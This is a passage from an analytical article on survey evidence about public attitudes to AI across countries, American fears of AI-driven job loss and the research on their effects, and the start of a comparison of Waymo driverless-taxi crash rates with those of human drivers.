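| Britain | 39 | 46 | 13 | 57 | 41 |
| Germany | 29 | 53 | 17 | 70 | 51 |
| Japan | 28 | 55 | 16 | 41 | 53 |
| India | 19 | 39 | 16 | 89 | 14 |
| Median of 25 countries | 34 | 42 | 16 | 55 | 34 |

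Among Indians who answered the question, about 26% were more concerned than excited about AI, 53% were equally concerned and excited, and 22% were more excited than concerned. These results are close to those in Germany and Japan. India looks far less worried than either country when the 26% of Indians who gave no answer are included.

### Opposite headlines from two new surveys

In September 2026, Pew and Gallup each published a survey of 37 countries, and their results seemed to conflict. Pew found pessimism about jobs and inequality, and growing concern about AI in some countries (Lippert, 2026, *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth*). Gallup found that optimism outweighed concern (Diego-Rosell, 2026, *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use*). In 34 of the 37 countries, more adults had positive than negative feelings about AI (Chalfant, 2026, *Adults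 worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds*).

In Pew's 2025 results, by contrast, concerned people outnumbered excited ones in 23 of 25 countries. The wording of the questions probably explains much of the difference. Pew asks about the *increased* use of AI in daily life, and someone who likes the tools they have may still not want more of them. It also asks about excitement, which is a stronger feeling than being positive. The pattern between countries was similar, though, as Gallup found high levels of worry in Western countries and Pew found concern especially widespread in high-income ones.

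In the AI Monitor, an online survey by the polling company Ipsos, people can say that AI makes them both excited and nervous. In Ipsos' *Conflicting Global Perceptions around AI present Mixed Signals for Brands*, an average of 52% of respondents across 30 countries said that products and services using AI made them excited, and 53% said the same products and services made them nervous. People in Thailand, Indonesia and Malaysia were among the most excited.

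Many articles cite Stanford University's annual AI Index as further evidence of this optimism, but its international charts largely reuse the Ipsos data. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), people in many of the 30 countries surveyed became more likely between 2022 and 2025 to say that AI's benefits outweigh its drawbacks. Stanford HAI's *Public Opinion* (2026), a summary of the report's chapter on public opinion, describes Southeast Asian countries as among the world's most optimistic. It bases this on the more than 80% of people in Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Singapore who expect AI to change their lives profoundly within three to five years, but people can expect such changes without approving of them.

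The University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG ran one of the largest studies, with about 48,000 respondents in 47 countries. Published in 2025, it found that 66% used AI, although most did not trust it. Using AI without trusting it is therefore not unique to the United States.

### Are poorer countries more favourable?

Pew's 2025 figures support a weak version of the common claim that poorer countries welcome AI and rich ones fear it. Nine of the 25 countries surveyed are middle-income by the World Bank's definition: Argentina, Brazil, India, Indonesia, Kenya, Mexico, Nigeria, South Africa and Turkey. The table compares their medians with those of the 16 high-income countries.

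| Median of each group | Middle-income (%) | High-income (%) |
|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited | 31 | 36 |
| More concerned, excluding people who gave no answer | 34 | 37 |
| More excited than concerned | 16 | 15.5 |

People in the poorer countries were slightly less worried, but hardly more excited. Attitudes varied far more within each group of countries than between the groups. In Brazil, 48% of people were more concerned than excited, similar to the United States. South Korea, a rich country, had the lowest share of any country, at 16%.

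Even the small difference may come from how Pew collected the answers. It interviewed people face to face in all nine middle-income countries but in only one high-income country, Israel. In the other high-income countries it interviewed people by phone, except in the United States and Australia, where nearly everyone answered online. People tend to sound more favourable when talking to an interviewer, which could lower reported concern in the middle-income countries. The United States and Australia were also among the three countries with the most concern. But the third was Italy, where people answered by phone, so the method can't be the whole explanation.

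Pew's 2026 survey covers more countries and points more clearly to a difference by income. It found that people in high-income countries were more concerned about AI and more likely to expect it to reduce the number of jobs (Southern, 2026, *More People Expect AI To Cut Jobs Than Add Them, Pew Finds*).

Online surveys usually make people in poorer countries look more enthusiastic about AI than they are. In Sweden, almost every adult uses the internet, so an online sample can draw on nearly the whole population. In India or Nigeria, many adults are not online, and those who join survey panels are more likely to live in cities, have more schooling and use smartphones heavily. Quotas for age, sex and region don't fully correct for this, because an office worker in Lagos can't reliably stand in for a farmer of the same age.

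People whom online samples miss tend to view AI differently. Poushter and colleagues found that people with less education were generally more concerned, and that people who were online almost constantly were more likely to be excited. In Greece, 20% of near-constant internet users were more concerned than excited, compared with 52% of people who went online less often. Greece is one of the most worried countries, but a survey that reached only near-constant users would make it look like one of the least worried.

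A country's apparent attitude to AI can depend heavily on the survey used. Indonesians are among the most excited about AI in Ipsos' online survey, but in Pew's face-to-face interviews only 14% were more excited than concerned and 32% were more concerned than excited, both slightly below the 25-country medians. The two surveys also asked different questions, so differences between the samples may explain only part of the contrast.

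### Benefits and risks as separate scales

Pew asked people to weigh concern against excitement, whereas *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) measured perceived benefits and risks separately. Ipsos surveyed 1,000 internet users in each of nine countries for the study in early 2026. Respondents rated their agreement, from 1 to 7, with four statements about benefits, such as AI bringing economic growth, and four about risks, such as unemployment and loss of control. The last column shows how appropriate people found six military uses of AI, on a similar scale.

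| Country | Benefits | Risks | Benefits minus risks | Military uses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 5.24 | 4.56 | +0.68 | 5.39 |
| Taiwan | 5.00 | 5.12 | −0.12 | 5.30 |
| Italy | 4.45 | 4.99 | −0.54 | 5.00 |
| Spain | 4.69 | 5.28 | −0.59 | 5.15 |
| Germany | 4.25 | 4.91 | −0.66 | 4.83 |
| United States | 4.55 | 5.30 | −0.75 | 4.88 |
| Finland | 4.11 | 5.07 | −0.96 | 4.79 |
| Britain | 4.37 | 5.39 | −1.02 | 4.61 |
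| France | 4.25 | 5.43 | −1.18 | 4.97 |

All nine countries scored above the midpoint for both the perceived benefits and the perceived risks of AI. Apart from China, countries that saw more benefit did not tend to see less risk. Americans, for example, saw more of both than Germans did. The correlation between benefit and risk scores is −0.50 across all nine countries, but without China it is 0.07, which is practically no relationship.

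The separate scales also change the ranking of countries. Americans were 11 points more likely than Britons to be mainly concerned in Pew's survey, but the difference between their risk scores here could be due to chance. Italians were much more concerned than the French in Pew's survey, yet they gave lower risk scores. A country's rank therefore depends heavily on the question asked, and small differences in rank mean little.

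### Agreement and translation

Some people tend to agree with whatever statement they are shown, which survey researchers call acquiescence. If this is more common in one country than another, people in that country will score higher on AI's benefits even if they like AI no better. Jungherr and colleagues also asked people to rate two opposing statements, which allow a rough test. One was that war is sometimes necessary to protect a country's interests, and the other was that military force is never justified. Someone who firmly accepts one should reject the other, so the two ratings should add up to about 8. The averages added up to 8.4 in Britain, 8.5 in Germany and 8.7 in the United States, but 9.5 in China and 9.9 in Taiwan.

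China and Taiwan also had the highest benefit scores, so acquiescence probably inflates their apparent enthusiasm. Subtracting the risk score from the benefit score removes most of this effect, because a habit of agreeing raises both. China is still the only country where people saw more benefit than risk. Acquiescence can't explain China's low risk score either, because it would have raised that score.

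China's result has other weaknesses. Some people may hesitate to criticise a technology their government promotes. Also, one statement on each scale is about political parties trying to win over voters, which makes little sense in a one-party state. But leaving out both statements barely changes the result. China's difference becomes +0.71 and the American difference becomes −0.84.

Translation can also alter scores. The researchers wrote the questionnaire in German and had it translated into English, then from English into the other languages. Two of the risk statements became milder in English. In the German version, AI *will* destroy many jobs and lead to high unemployment, while in the English version it is *likely* to cause widespread job displacement and unemployment. Similarly, uncontrolled AI *will* be an existential threat in the German version and *could* pose one in the English.

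People agree more readily with a milder statement. British scores were an average of 0.72 points higher than German ones on these two statements, but only 0.23 points higher on the other two, where the wording matches closely. Germans may still be somewhat less worried than Britons, as Pew also found, but the translation probably exaggerates the difference.

Researchers can test whether people with the same underlying view give the same ratings in different countries. When Jungherr and colleagues tested the military questions this way, the combined score failed, so they treat countries' averages as approximate and rely mainly on comparisons between people within each country.

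### Possible reasons for the differences

**Economic growth.** People who have seen incomes rise as new technology arrived may expect the same from AI. Ipsos found that excitement about AI tended to be highest in countries where most people thought it would help their economy. In Jungherr and colleagues' survey, average agreement that AI would bring strong economic growth was highest in China (5.36) and Taiwan (5.23) and lowest in Finland (4.22).

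This evidence is nearly circular, though, because expecting AI to help the economy is already a favourable view of it. The explanation is about growth that people have lived through, and the evidence for that is mixed. South Korea became rich within living memory, and its people have very little concern about AI. But the American economy has grown faster than Japan's for most of the past three decades, and Americans are far more worried about AI than the Japanese.

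**Trust in government** is a better-supported explanation. Across Pew's 25 countries, the correlation between trusting one's own country to regulate AI and being mainly concerned about AI is −0.51, so differences in trust could account for about a quarter of the variation in concern. The correlation is still −0.42 without India, the most trusting country. Poushter and colleagues also found the relationship within 19 of the countries, where people who were mainly excited about AI had more trust in their country to regulate it than people who were mainly concerned.

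Australia and Japan are clear exceptions, however. Australians were more likely than the Japanese to trust their country (65% against 41%), but also more likely to be concerned (49% against 28%). It is also unclear whether trust reduces concern or the reverse, since people who like AI may see less need for strict rules and so be easier to satisfy.

Many people may also have been expressing a general view of politics rather than a judgement about AI rules. In most countries, supporters of the governing party were more trusting. In Turkey, 57% of people with a favourable opinion of the United States trusted it to regulate AI, compared with 12% of those with an unfavourable opinion. An average of 48% in Ipsos' survey trusted that companies using AI would protect their data, but that average can't show whether more trusting countries are keener on AI.

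**Exposure to job loss.** AI has so far been best at office work, which employs a larger share of people in rich countries, so people there may have more to fear. Pew's 2026 finding that job pessimism is more common in high-income countries fits this. But the surveys measured what people expect to happen to jobs, not how exposed their own jobs are. People can also fear for jobs and still be enthusiastic about AI. Taiwan's score on the unemployment statement (5.29) was about the same as those of Britain (5.36) and the United States (5.23), yet people in Taiwan saw much more benefit in AI.

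News reports could affect attitudes to AI because few people can observe its effects on elections or the economy for themselves. Pew asked how much people had heard or read about AI, but not whether what they heard was favourable. In many countries, people who had heard a lot were more likely to be excited. But concern was somewhat more common in countries where more people had heard a lot, although with only 25 countries this correlation (0.36) could be due to chance. More negative news in rich countries could produce this pattern, but so could anything else that rich countries share. A proper test would rate the tone of news in each country and compare it with changes in opinion.

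Younger people were less concerned in most of the countries. Because poorer countries usually have younger populations, age may explain part of the small difference by income, but it makes the American result more puzzling. Among people aged 50 and over, 54% of Americans and 38% of Japanese were mainly concerned, compared with 47% and 14% among those under 35. Young Germans (20%) and young Britons (31%) were also much less worried than young Americans, whose concern grew further in 2026. An explanation of American pessimism therefore needs to account for the young in particular, and differences in national wealth or growth don't obviously do that.

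### From general attitudes to a particular use

A country's general attitude to AI only partly predicts what its people will accept. Jungherr and colleagues tested this with six military uses, from analysing satellite images to a defence system that destroys enemy units without human intervention. Seeing benefits in AI was the best predictor of support. Among people who were alike in the other respects measured, those who scored one point higher on benefits scored 0.45 points higher on support for military AI. The next best predictor was a willingness to use military force.

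All the predictors together, including age, sex and education, accounted for about 39% of the variation in support for military AI, so most of it had other sources. For example, Britons saw slightly more benefit in AI than the French and were slightly more willing to use force, yet their support was 0.36 points lower. Some of this gap may arise because 28.5% of French respondents said they could not assess any of the six uses. People who gave no answer to these questions generally saw less benefit in AI, so French support would probably have been lower if those respondents had answered.

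The same people's support also depended heavily on how AI would be used. In Britain, average support was 5.08 for analysing satellite images and 3.89 for the system that kills without human intervention, which was the least popular use in all nine countries, including China. A moral objection to letting machines decide on life and death was almost unrelated to support for the six uses as a whole, but it clearly reduced support for the lethal system.

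People who saw more risk in AI were slightly more likely to support its military uses, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted. The researchers suggest that people who think AI is powerful and dangerous may want their own army to have it before an enemy does. The result could also reflect acquiescence, since people who pick high numbers throughout a survey would score high on both questions. Either way, a high risk score does not mean that someone wants to ban AI.

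Nationality explained only about 5% of the variation in support for military AI, and the rest was between people in the same country. Pew's figures on concern about AI also vary widely within countries. In Greece, 59% of people aged 50 and over were mainly concerned about AI, compared with 18% of those under 35. That 41-point gap is wider than the 34-point gap between the most and least concerned of Pew's 25 countries.

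## Fear of job loss and its effect on opinion

Fear that AI will take jobs varies with whose jobs a poll asks about. McClain and Park report that 71% of Americans in Pew's June 2026 survey expected AI to reduce the number of jobs in the country over the next 20 years, up from 64% in 2024. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll from the same month, 53% worried that AI could put them or someone in their household out of work, according to Reuters' *Half of Americans fear AI could put someone in their household out* (2026). Only 23% were concerned about AI taking their own job during 2026, according to Verasight's *About one in four Americans worry AI could take their job* (2026).

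### The country's jobs and one's own

Verasight's figure is low partly because 28% of its respondents did not work and so had no job to lose. Excluding them raises the share to about 32% (23.1 / 71.9). Polls of workers give similar results. A March 2026 Quinnipiac University poll found that 30% of employed people were concerned that AI might make their jobs obsolete. *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026) reports that 27% of workers told Gallup they worried that technology in general might do so.

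Questions about the country as a whole get much higher figures, including 63% in a February poll by YouGov (2026) and 68% in Verasight's *68% of Americans expect AI to cause widespread job losses* (2026).

| Poll | Answer | Who answered | Share (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew, June 2026 | AI will lead to fewer US jobs over 20 years | All adults | 71 |
| Quinnipiac, March 2026 | AI is likely to reduce job opportunities | All adults | 70 |
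| Verasight, May 2026 | AI will cause widespread job losses within ten years | All adults | 68 |
| YouGov, February 2026 | AI will reduce the number of US jobs | All adults | 63 |
| Reuters/Ipsos, June 2026 | Worried that AI could put someone in my household out of work | All adults | 53 |
| Quinnipiac, March 2026 | Concerned that AI may make my job obsolete | Employed adults | 30 |
| Gallup, reported September 2026 | Worried that technology could make my job obsolete | Workers | 27 |
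| Verasight, December 2025 to January 2026 | Concerned about AI taking my job in 2026 | All adults, including those without jobs | 23 |

The time span seems to matter less than one might expect. Quinnipiac set no time limit and Verasight asked about a single year, yet about the same share of workers were concerned. The answer options may have hidden a difference. Verasight offered only "very", "somewhat" and "not at all", while Quinnipiac also offered "not so concerned", which 21% of employed people chose. Some mildly uneasy people in Verasight's poll probably settled for "somewhat". Many people also probably answer such questions from a general feeling about AI and pay little attention to the time span.

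The household figure is higher partly because a household can contain several workers. If 30% of workers fear for their own jobs, and the fears of two people who live together are unrelated, the chance that at least one of them is afraid is

1 − 0.70² = 51%

This is close to the 53% in the Reuters/Ipsos poll. But many households have one worker or none, and couples probably tend to share their worries, so the number of workers can't explain the whole difference. The wording probably also contributes, since respondents only had to worry about something that could happen to any member of the household.

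Quinnipiac's poll gives the cleanest comparison because it asked the same people about AI's effect on job opportunities in general and on their own job. It found that 71% of white-collar and 73% of blue-collar workers expected AI to reduce job opportunities, but only 30% of all employed people were concerned about their own job. Tamilla Triantoro, a business professor at Quinnipiac, thinks people find it easier to predict a tougher market than to imagine themselves losing out. She may be right, but the two answers are compatible. If AI eliminated one job in ten, there would be fewer jobs, but most of the people who had felt safe in theirs would keep them.

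Arntz, Blesse and Doerrenberg (2024) found the same contrast in a survey of people in the United States and Germany. A majority saw digital technology and automation as a major threat to overall employment, while a quarter were concerned about their own prospects. The paper first appeared in July 2022, before ChatGPT's release.

Americans have grown more worried about both the country's job supply and their own jobs. In Quinnipiac's polls, the share of Americans expecting fewer job opportunities rose from 56% in April 2025 to 70% in March 2026, and the share of employed people concerned about their own jobs rose from 21% to 30%. Gallup's figure for workers rose by seven points in a year. YouGov found no significant change in expectations for the country between September 2025 and February 2026, so much of the rise in Quinnipiac's polls may have come before September 2025.

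### What has happened to jobs so far

The best-known evidence that AI is already affecting employment comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025), which used payroll records from ADP, the largest payroll software provider in the United States. In occupations where AI can do many of the tasks, such as software engineering and customer service, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 declined relative to that of people their age in less exposed occupations. The relative decline was 13% in the first version of the paper, as Karger and colleagues note, and 16% in the November 2025 version.

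An August 2026 revision of *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, with data up to June, puts the gap at 19%. These figures don't all use the same method, so they exaggerate the gap's growth. On a single measure, it grew from about 15% in July 2025 to 19% in June 2026, according to 冷眸's *年轻人的困境，不只是“更难找工作”* (2026), an article on the Chinese website Huxiu.

The 19% is easy to misread as the share of young workers who lost their jobs. It measures how far employment in exposed occupations is below the level it would have reached by keeping pace with less exposed ones. Suppose that employment in the less exposed occupations grew by 10%, from 100 to 110. Employment in the exposed ones would then be

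0.81 × 110 ≈ 89

In this example, employment in exposed occupations has fallen by 11%, and the rest of the gap is growth that did not happen. Most of the actual gap comes from employers hiring fewer young people, rather than from more of them leaving or losing jobs. Experienced workers show no comparable gap. Where AI mainly helps people do their work, employment is flat or rising. Brynjolfsson and colleagues find no evidence of widespread job displacement across the economy.

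They also treat the gap as an early warning sign rather than proof that AI caused it. The gap persists when they exclude technology firms and when they account for rising interest rates and remote work. But it shrinks when they account for education, and some of the divergence began before generative AI. It is also larger in ADP's records than in national surveys.

Two European studies did not find that the firms using AI most had cut back most, as would be expected if AI were replacing young workers. Karger and colleagues describe a 2025 study by Humlum and Vestergaard, who found a similar decline among young workers in Denmark but no strong link to whether their employers had adopted generative AI. *Generative AI*, an October 2026 article by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, reports that permanent hires of young people in France have fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022.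 But fewer contracts are also ending, and total employment does not differ significantly between firms that use AI intensively and other firms.

These results weaken the case that AI caused the decline but don't refute it. AI could reduce employment even at firms that have not yet adopted it. Such a firm may put off hiring because it expects to need fewer juniors, or may lose customers to a competitor that uses AI.

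American graduates also had no unusual trouble finding work in the summer of 2026. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, used the government's monthly household survey to study people aged 22 to 25 with a bachelor's degree who had left education. Their unemployment rate is normally almost two percentage points higher in June, July and August than in the rest of the year, so Fairlie and Wu compared the summer of 2026 with earlier summers. They found no spike, and no significant rise relative to older graduates or to young people without degrees. A broader measure, which included graduates who wanted a job but were not looking for one, was nearly two points higher but did not rise significantly either.

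This can be true even if exposed occupations have become harder to enter. A graduate who can't find work as a programmer may take a job in a shop, which lowers employment in programming without adding to unemployment. A household survey could also miss a modest effect because it includes far fewer recent graduates than there are young workers in ADP's payroll records.

Few workers say they have lost a job to AI. Jeffrey Dixon, a sociologist at the College of the Holy Cross, had YouGov ask 1,250 American workers in the summer of 2026 whether they had lost one to AI since 2023. According to SmarterArticles' blog post *AI and the Jobs Never Posted* (2026), about 3% said yes, while about 9% said they had received a promotion or other advancement related to AI. The 3% is only about 38 people, and a survey of workers may miss people who lost a job and have not found another. It also does not count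 jobs that employers decided not to advertise.

The evidence therefore gives little support to the idea that AI has already caused mass unemployment, but most poll respondents were predicting the next 10 or 20 years, and figures up to 2026 can't show whether they are right. A worker can also reasonably be "somewhat concerned" about a 5% chance of losing their job. The evidence best fits young people's fears about starting a career. In Quinnipiac's poll, 81% of adults born in 1997 or later expected fewer job opportunities, the highest share of any generation.

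### Why correlations can't show what the fear does

If fear of job loss makes people dislike AI, dislike should rise and fall with that fear. Pew's surveys allow a check by age group because they asked about both jobs and general concern in 2024 and 2026. The last column of the table shows the change in the share of people more concerned than excited about AI.

| Age | Expecting fewer jobs, 2024 (%) | Expecting fewer jobs, 2026 (%) | Change (points) | Change in concern about AI (points) |
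|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 61 | 73 | +12 | +16 |
| 30–49 | 66 | 74 | +8 | +4 |
| 65+ | 58 | 63 | +5 | 0 |
| 50–64 | 69 | 72 | +3 | −9 |

The more an age group's pessimism about jobs grew, the more its concern about AI grew. This suggests a link, but there are only four groups, and several of the changes are small enough to be due to chance. Across the whole population, pessimism about jobs rose by 7 points while concern rose by only 1. So either the growing fear for jobs had little effect on overall opinion, or something else offset its effect.

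Even a strong correlation between fear of job loss and dislike of AI would not show that the fear came first. People may dislike AI for other reasons, such as fake videos or distrust of the companies, and that dislike may lead them to expect bad effects everywhere, including on jobs.

Something else could also cause both the fear of job loss and people's opinions of AI. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 61% of Democrats and 47% of Republicans worried about jobs in their household, although the worry was fairly even across age, sex and education. Some of the party difference may come from the kinds of work Democrats and Republicans do. But it probably also reflects feelings about politics or the economy, which could affect people's views of AI as well.

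A poor job market could have the same effect. *Concern about finding a job is spiking* (Brown and Rothschild, 2026) reports, from a series of surveys, that Americans' concern about whether people who want work can find it was rising sharply by October 2026. Someone who gets no reply to fifty job applications might become gloomier about both jobs and AI, whatever the reason.

Researchers can adjust only for traits they have measured, such as party and income. Fear of automation can also affect opinion without turning people against technology. *Misattributed blame*, a study of attitudes to globalisation, argues that people who lose out economically often blame the wrong cause, so that workers threatened by machines may turn against trade or immigration instead. So a weak correlation between job fear and dislike of AI would not prove that the fear is harmless.

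Interviewing the same people several times would help show whether the fear or the dislike came first. An experiment gives a clearer answer. If researchers randomly choose who reads about job losses, the groups should be alike in everything else, so any later difference beyond chance comes from the reading.

### Experiments on the threat of automation

Political scientist Baobao Zhang ran some of the earliest experiments of this kind. If people blame trade and immigrants for job losses that machines cause, learning about automation should reduce their opposition to trade and immigration and increase their support for policies that prepare workers for new technology. Zhang found neither change in three studies, according to Berkman Klein Center's *No rage against machines* (2019). Axios' *Automation, immigration and fear* (2019) reports that participants kept their views on trade and immigration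 even after seeing evidence that automation was the bigger threat to jobs.

Automation may have seemed remote in 2019, so Menon and Zhang (2025) tested whether a closer threat would have more effect. In *Future Shock or Future Shrug?*, they randomly assigned 2,440 American adults to a control group or to one of three messages, which said that "transformative AI" would cause job losses by 2026, 2030 or 2060. In general, the earlier dates did not make people more concerned about job loss than the later ones did. Nor did they increase support for a universal basic income, limits on automation or retraining.

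When Menon and Zhang combined the results for the three messages, they found that people who had read any of them were more concerned about unemployment caused by technology than the control group was, but no more supportive of the policies.

The experiment could have missed small effects. If the four groups were equal, each had about 610 people. For a yes-or-no question on which opinion splits evenly, the margin of error for the difference between two groups is

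1.96 × √(0.25/610 + 0.25/610) ≈ 0.056

An effect smaller than about 5.6 points would therefore have been hard to distinguish from chance. When the three messages are combined and compared with the control group, this threshold is about 4.6 points. The experiment is good evidence against a large change in policy preferences, but a change of 2 or 3 points remains possible.

People may also have learned little from the messages. Most Americans already expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, and people who have heard many such warnings may not change their minds after one more.

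An average effect of zero can also result from opposite changes in opinion that cancel out. Arntz and colleagues gave some participants, chosen at random, scientific information on how automation was likely to affect the labour market. The information reduced their concerns, but its effect on the policies they wanted depended on their prior beliefs, and some groups moved in opposite directions.

Golin and Rauh, in *The Impact of Fear of Automation*, surveyed a representative sample of the American workforce. Workers who were more afraid of losing their job to robots or AI tended to want higher taxes and more government handouts, and were more likely to intend to retrain or join a union. Telling workers how likely people in their occupation were to lose their jobs also changed the levels of taxes and handouts they wanted. The researchers chose at random which workers received this information,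 so this result is stronger evidence of an effect than the correlations. Menon and Zhang studied different policies, which may be why their results differ.

Fear may also increase support for slowing technology more than support for helping the people it displaces. Gallego, Kuo and colleagues (2022), in *Technological Risk and Policy Preferences*, found this in both correlations and an experiment. People who were concerned about technology tended to favour slowing innovation but showed little sign of wanting more compensation for workers. On average, though, respondents thought new technology had good effects at work, and few wanted to slow it down. They answered before ChatGPT was released, and many more Americans now say AI is developing too fast.

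People can want more social protection without fearing AI or being hostile to it. *Rage Against the Machine?* (Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia, 2024) tested how using generative AI affected 1,041 working-age adults in Britain. Participants who used it did not feel more at risk, and they became more positive about the technology and more supportive of progressive social policy.

Most of these experiments measured views on policy, not whether people liked AI. Of those views, support for limiting automation is the closest to a negative opinion of AI. Menon and Zhang found no effect on this support, while Gallego and colleagues found that it was linked to concern. Job fear may well make people somewhat more negative about AI, but experiments have not shown that it is a major cause of the hostility in recent polls.

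### Being replaced by a robot or by a person

People's reactions to job loss also depend on whether a person or a machine takes the job. In *Psychological reactions to human versus robotic job replacement*, Granulo, Fuchs and Puntoni (2019) had participants imagine a company replacing its staff with either new employees or robots. The staff lost their jobs in both cases, so any difference in reaction had to come from who or what replaced them.

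Most people would rather lose their own job to a robot than to another person, but would rather see a person take someone else's job, according to *People prefer their jobs to be taken by robots, not other workers* (Reynolds, 2019). When participants imagined other people being replaced, 67% preferred that humans take over the jobs, but only 40% did when they imagined being one of the staff replaced. In a later study in the series, the researchers asked how sad, angry or frustrated people would feel and found the same reversal. The full series had almost 2,000 participants in North America and Europe.

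Granulo and colleagues attribute the reversal to how people compare themselves with their replacements: they compare their talent and worth with another worker's much more than with a machine's. But participants saw a robot as the greater threat to their economic future, presumably because a machine that can do their job in one company can do it in others. People who lose work to machines may therefore suffer less damage to their self-esteem but have more reason to retrain.

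These are reactions to imagined events, and someone who actually lost their income might not find it comforting to have been replaced by software. Still, the results may help explain why polls about the country's jobs are so much more negative than polls about people's own. Respondents asked about the country answer as observers, who dislike seeing machines replace people, while respondents asked about their own job think about themselves and find replacement by a machine less insulting than replacement by a person. But the experiments measured preferences and emotions rather than expectations, so they can explain only part of the difference.

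### Job fear and trust in democracy

The belief that AI destroys jobs may also affect how people see their political system. Granulo, Raff and Fuchs (2026), in *Perceiving AI as labor-replacing reduces democratic legitimacy and political engagement*, first analyzed survey data from 37,079 people in 38 European countries. In most of these countries, the prevailing view was that AI destroys more jobs than it creates. People who held this view were less satisfied with democracy and less politically engaged with technology, even after the researchers allowed for political and social differences.

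Researchers tested whether expecting AI to replace workers affects political attitudes in an experiment with 1,202 people in Britain, which they repeated with 1,200 in the United States. Participants saw a future in which AI either replaced human workers or created new jobs. In both countries, those who saw AI replacing workers reported less trust in democracy and were less willing to take part in political decisions about AI.

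The effects could still be modest. If each experiment divided its participants equally between the two futures, a simple test would detect a difference of about

1.96 × √(1/600 + 1/600) ≈ 0.11

standard deviations, which is small by the usual standards of psychology. A statistically significant result therefore does not have to be a large one.

The comparison also leaves unclear whether reading about lost jobs lowered trust or reading about new ones raised it. A third group that read nothing about jobs would settle this. In LMU's *Perception of AI influences attitudes toward democracy* (2026), Granulo suggests that communication could change people's beliefs about AI and work, for example by stressing that democratic choices can shape the future. Menon and Zhang's results give some reason to doubt this, since most of what they told people about timing made no difference.

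Voting records offer some support from outside the laboratory. Chugunova, Keller and Samila (2023) studied American federal elections from 2000 to 2016 and found that turnout fell significantly in counties where industry used more robots, but not in counties that faced more competition from imports, although robots and imports had similar effects on incomes. In a survey experiment, the researchers traced the difference to beliefs about whether government action can help. People who think nothing can be done about machines may see less point in voting. This would explain how fear of job loss could lead people to withdraw from politics rather than make new demands, although industrial robots are a different technology from chatbots.

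### Jobs or fairness

A rival explanation is that people care less about the number of jobs than about who gains from AI. *Americans expect a jobless AI boom* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports an October survey of more than 7,300 American adults, who expected AI to grow the economy but not to create jobs. People who expect this may object that companies will keep the profits while workers bear the losses. Arntz and colleagues also found that a majority saw technology as a cause of rising inequality.

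Borwein, Magistro and colleagues (2026) provide the most detailed evidence on who people think will gain from AI in *Causal Beliefs and the Potential for Political Backlash Against AI*. In November 2023 they surveyed 6,056 Americans and Canadians from YouGov's panel. Respondents watched a short video about ChatGPT, then answered eight questions about how a company's adoption of generative AI would affect profits, demand, product quality, prices, workers' skills, inequality among workers in the same occupation, wages and hiring. They generally expected companies to gain, mainly through higher profits, but few expected higher wages or more hiring.

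The researchers then statistically grouped people by their pattern of answers. The largest group, 37.5%, expected AI to replace workers' skills, lower wages and hiring, worsen products and raise prices, so that only companies would gain. A further 33.5% expected AI to make workers better at their jobs and to improve products. Another 17% mostly did not know, and 12% expected little change.

The more optimistic 33.5% also tended to think that hiring would fall, so expecting fewer jobs is not enough to give someone a negative view of AI's economic effects. They differed from the most negative group in whether they thought workers and consumers would get anything in return. Similarly, in the international surveys, people in Taiwan expect about as much unemployment from AI as Americans do but see more benefit in it.

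The policies that people chose fit the fairness explanation less well. When respondents could pick up to three policies from a list, the most negative group was more likely than the optimists to choose taxing and regulating AI, and also more likely to choose reducing immigration. A tax on AI fits either explanation, because it slows adoption and takes money from the companies that profit. Reducing immigration does not share those profits, but people may see it as a way to protect jobs. Karger and colleagues found support among the public they surveyed for both a basic income, which would share the gains, and a job guarantee, which would protect employment.

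Many people also doubt that there will be gains to share. In YouGov's February poll, 45% of Americans expected AI to have a mostly negative effect on the economy and 16% a mostly positive one. This can be consistent with the survey Berkowitz reports, since people can expect faster growth and still think AI will be bad for the economy overall. But the fairness explanation works best for people who expect AI to produce wealth, and it is unclear how many worried people expect that.

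Borwein and colleagues' results are also correlations, so they don't establish cause. People who expected lower wages also expected worse products and higher prices, which could reflect a considered view of the economy or simply be a way of expressing dislike. Some respondents first read about ways AI could benefit different types of workers, but this hardly changed their predictions. The political links are not stable either. In the 2023 survey, the most negative Americans were more likely than the optimists to have voted for Donald Trump in 2020, but by June 2026 it was Democrats who worried more about their households' jobs.

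Fear of job loss is hard to separate from concern about fairness, because most people live on wages and would lose out from AI mainly by losing their jobs. An experiment could separate the two by telling all participants about the same number of job losses but varying who receives the profits: shareholders, customers through lower prices, or the displaced workers. If opinion of AI improved a great deal when workers received a share, fairness would be the better explanation. If it barely changed, that would suggest people value the work itself or don't believe anyone would pay them.

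## Driverless taxis: their safety record and people's willingness to ride

In YouGov's *Driverless Cars* (2026), an opt-in poll of 1,112 Americans in May, 59% named job losses for human drivers as a disadvantage of driverless taxis, and the same share named technical malfunctions. When asked which is currently safer to ride in, 65% chose a car driven by an average person and 7% chose a driverless car. Crash records, however, suggest that driverless cars are safer, at least in the cities where most driverless taxis now operate.

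### Crash rates for Waymo and human drivers

The most detailed records come from Waymo, which is owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, and runs driverless taxis in more than ten American cities. Waymo regularly publishes comparisons between its cars and human drivers. The latest covers 271.3 million miles that its cars drove with no human driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta through June 2026. The table gives crashes per million miles, regardless of who was at fault.

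| Type of crash | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone suffers an injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| An airbag opens in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Someone suffers a serious injury or dies | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

Over the whole distance, Waymo's cars were in about 180 crashes that injured someone, while human drivers would have been in about 1,020. For crashes with a serious injury or a death, Waymo's cars were in about 3, and human drivers would have been in about 58.

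The advantage was largest at intersections, where Waymo had 15 injury crashes against a benchmark of 404. Injury crashes involving pedestrians were 93% lower. The smallest reduction was in rear-end crashes (88 against 169), which made up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes.

### How Waymo estimates the human rate

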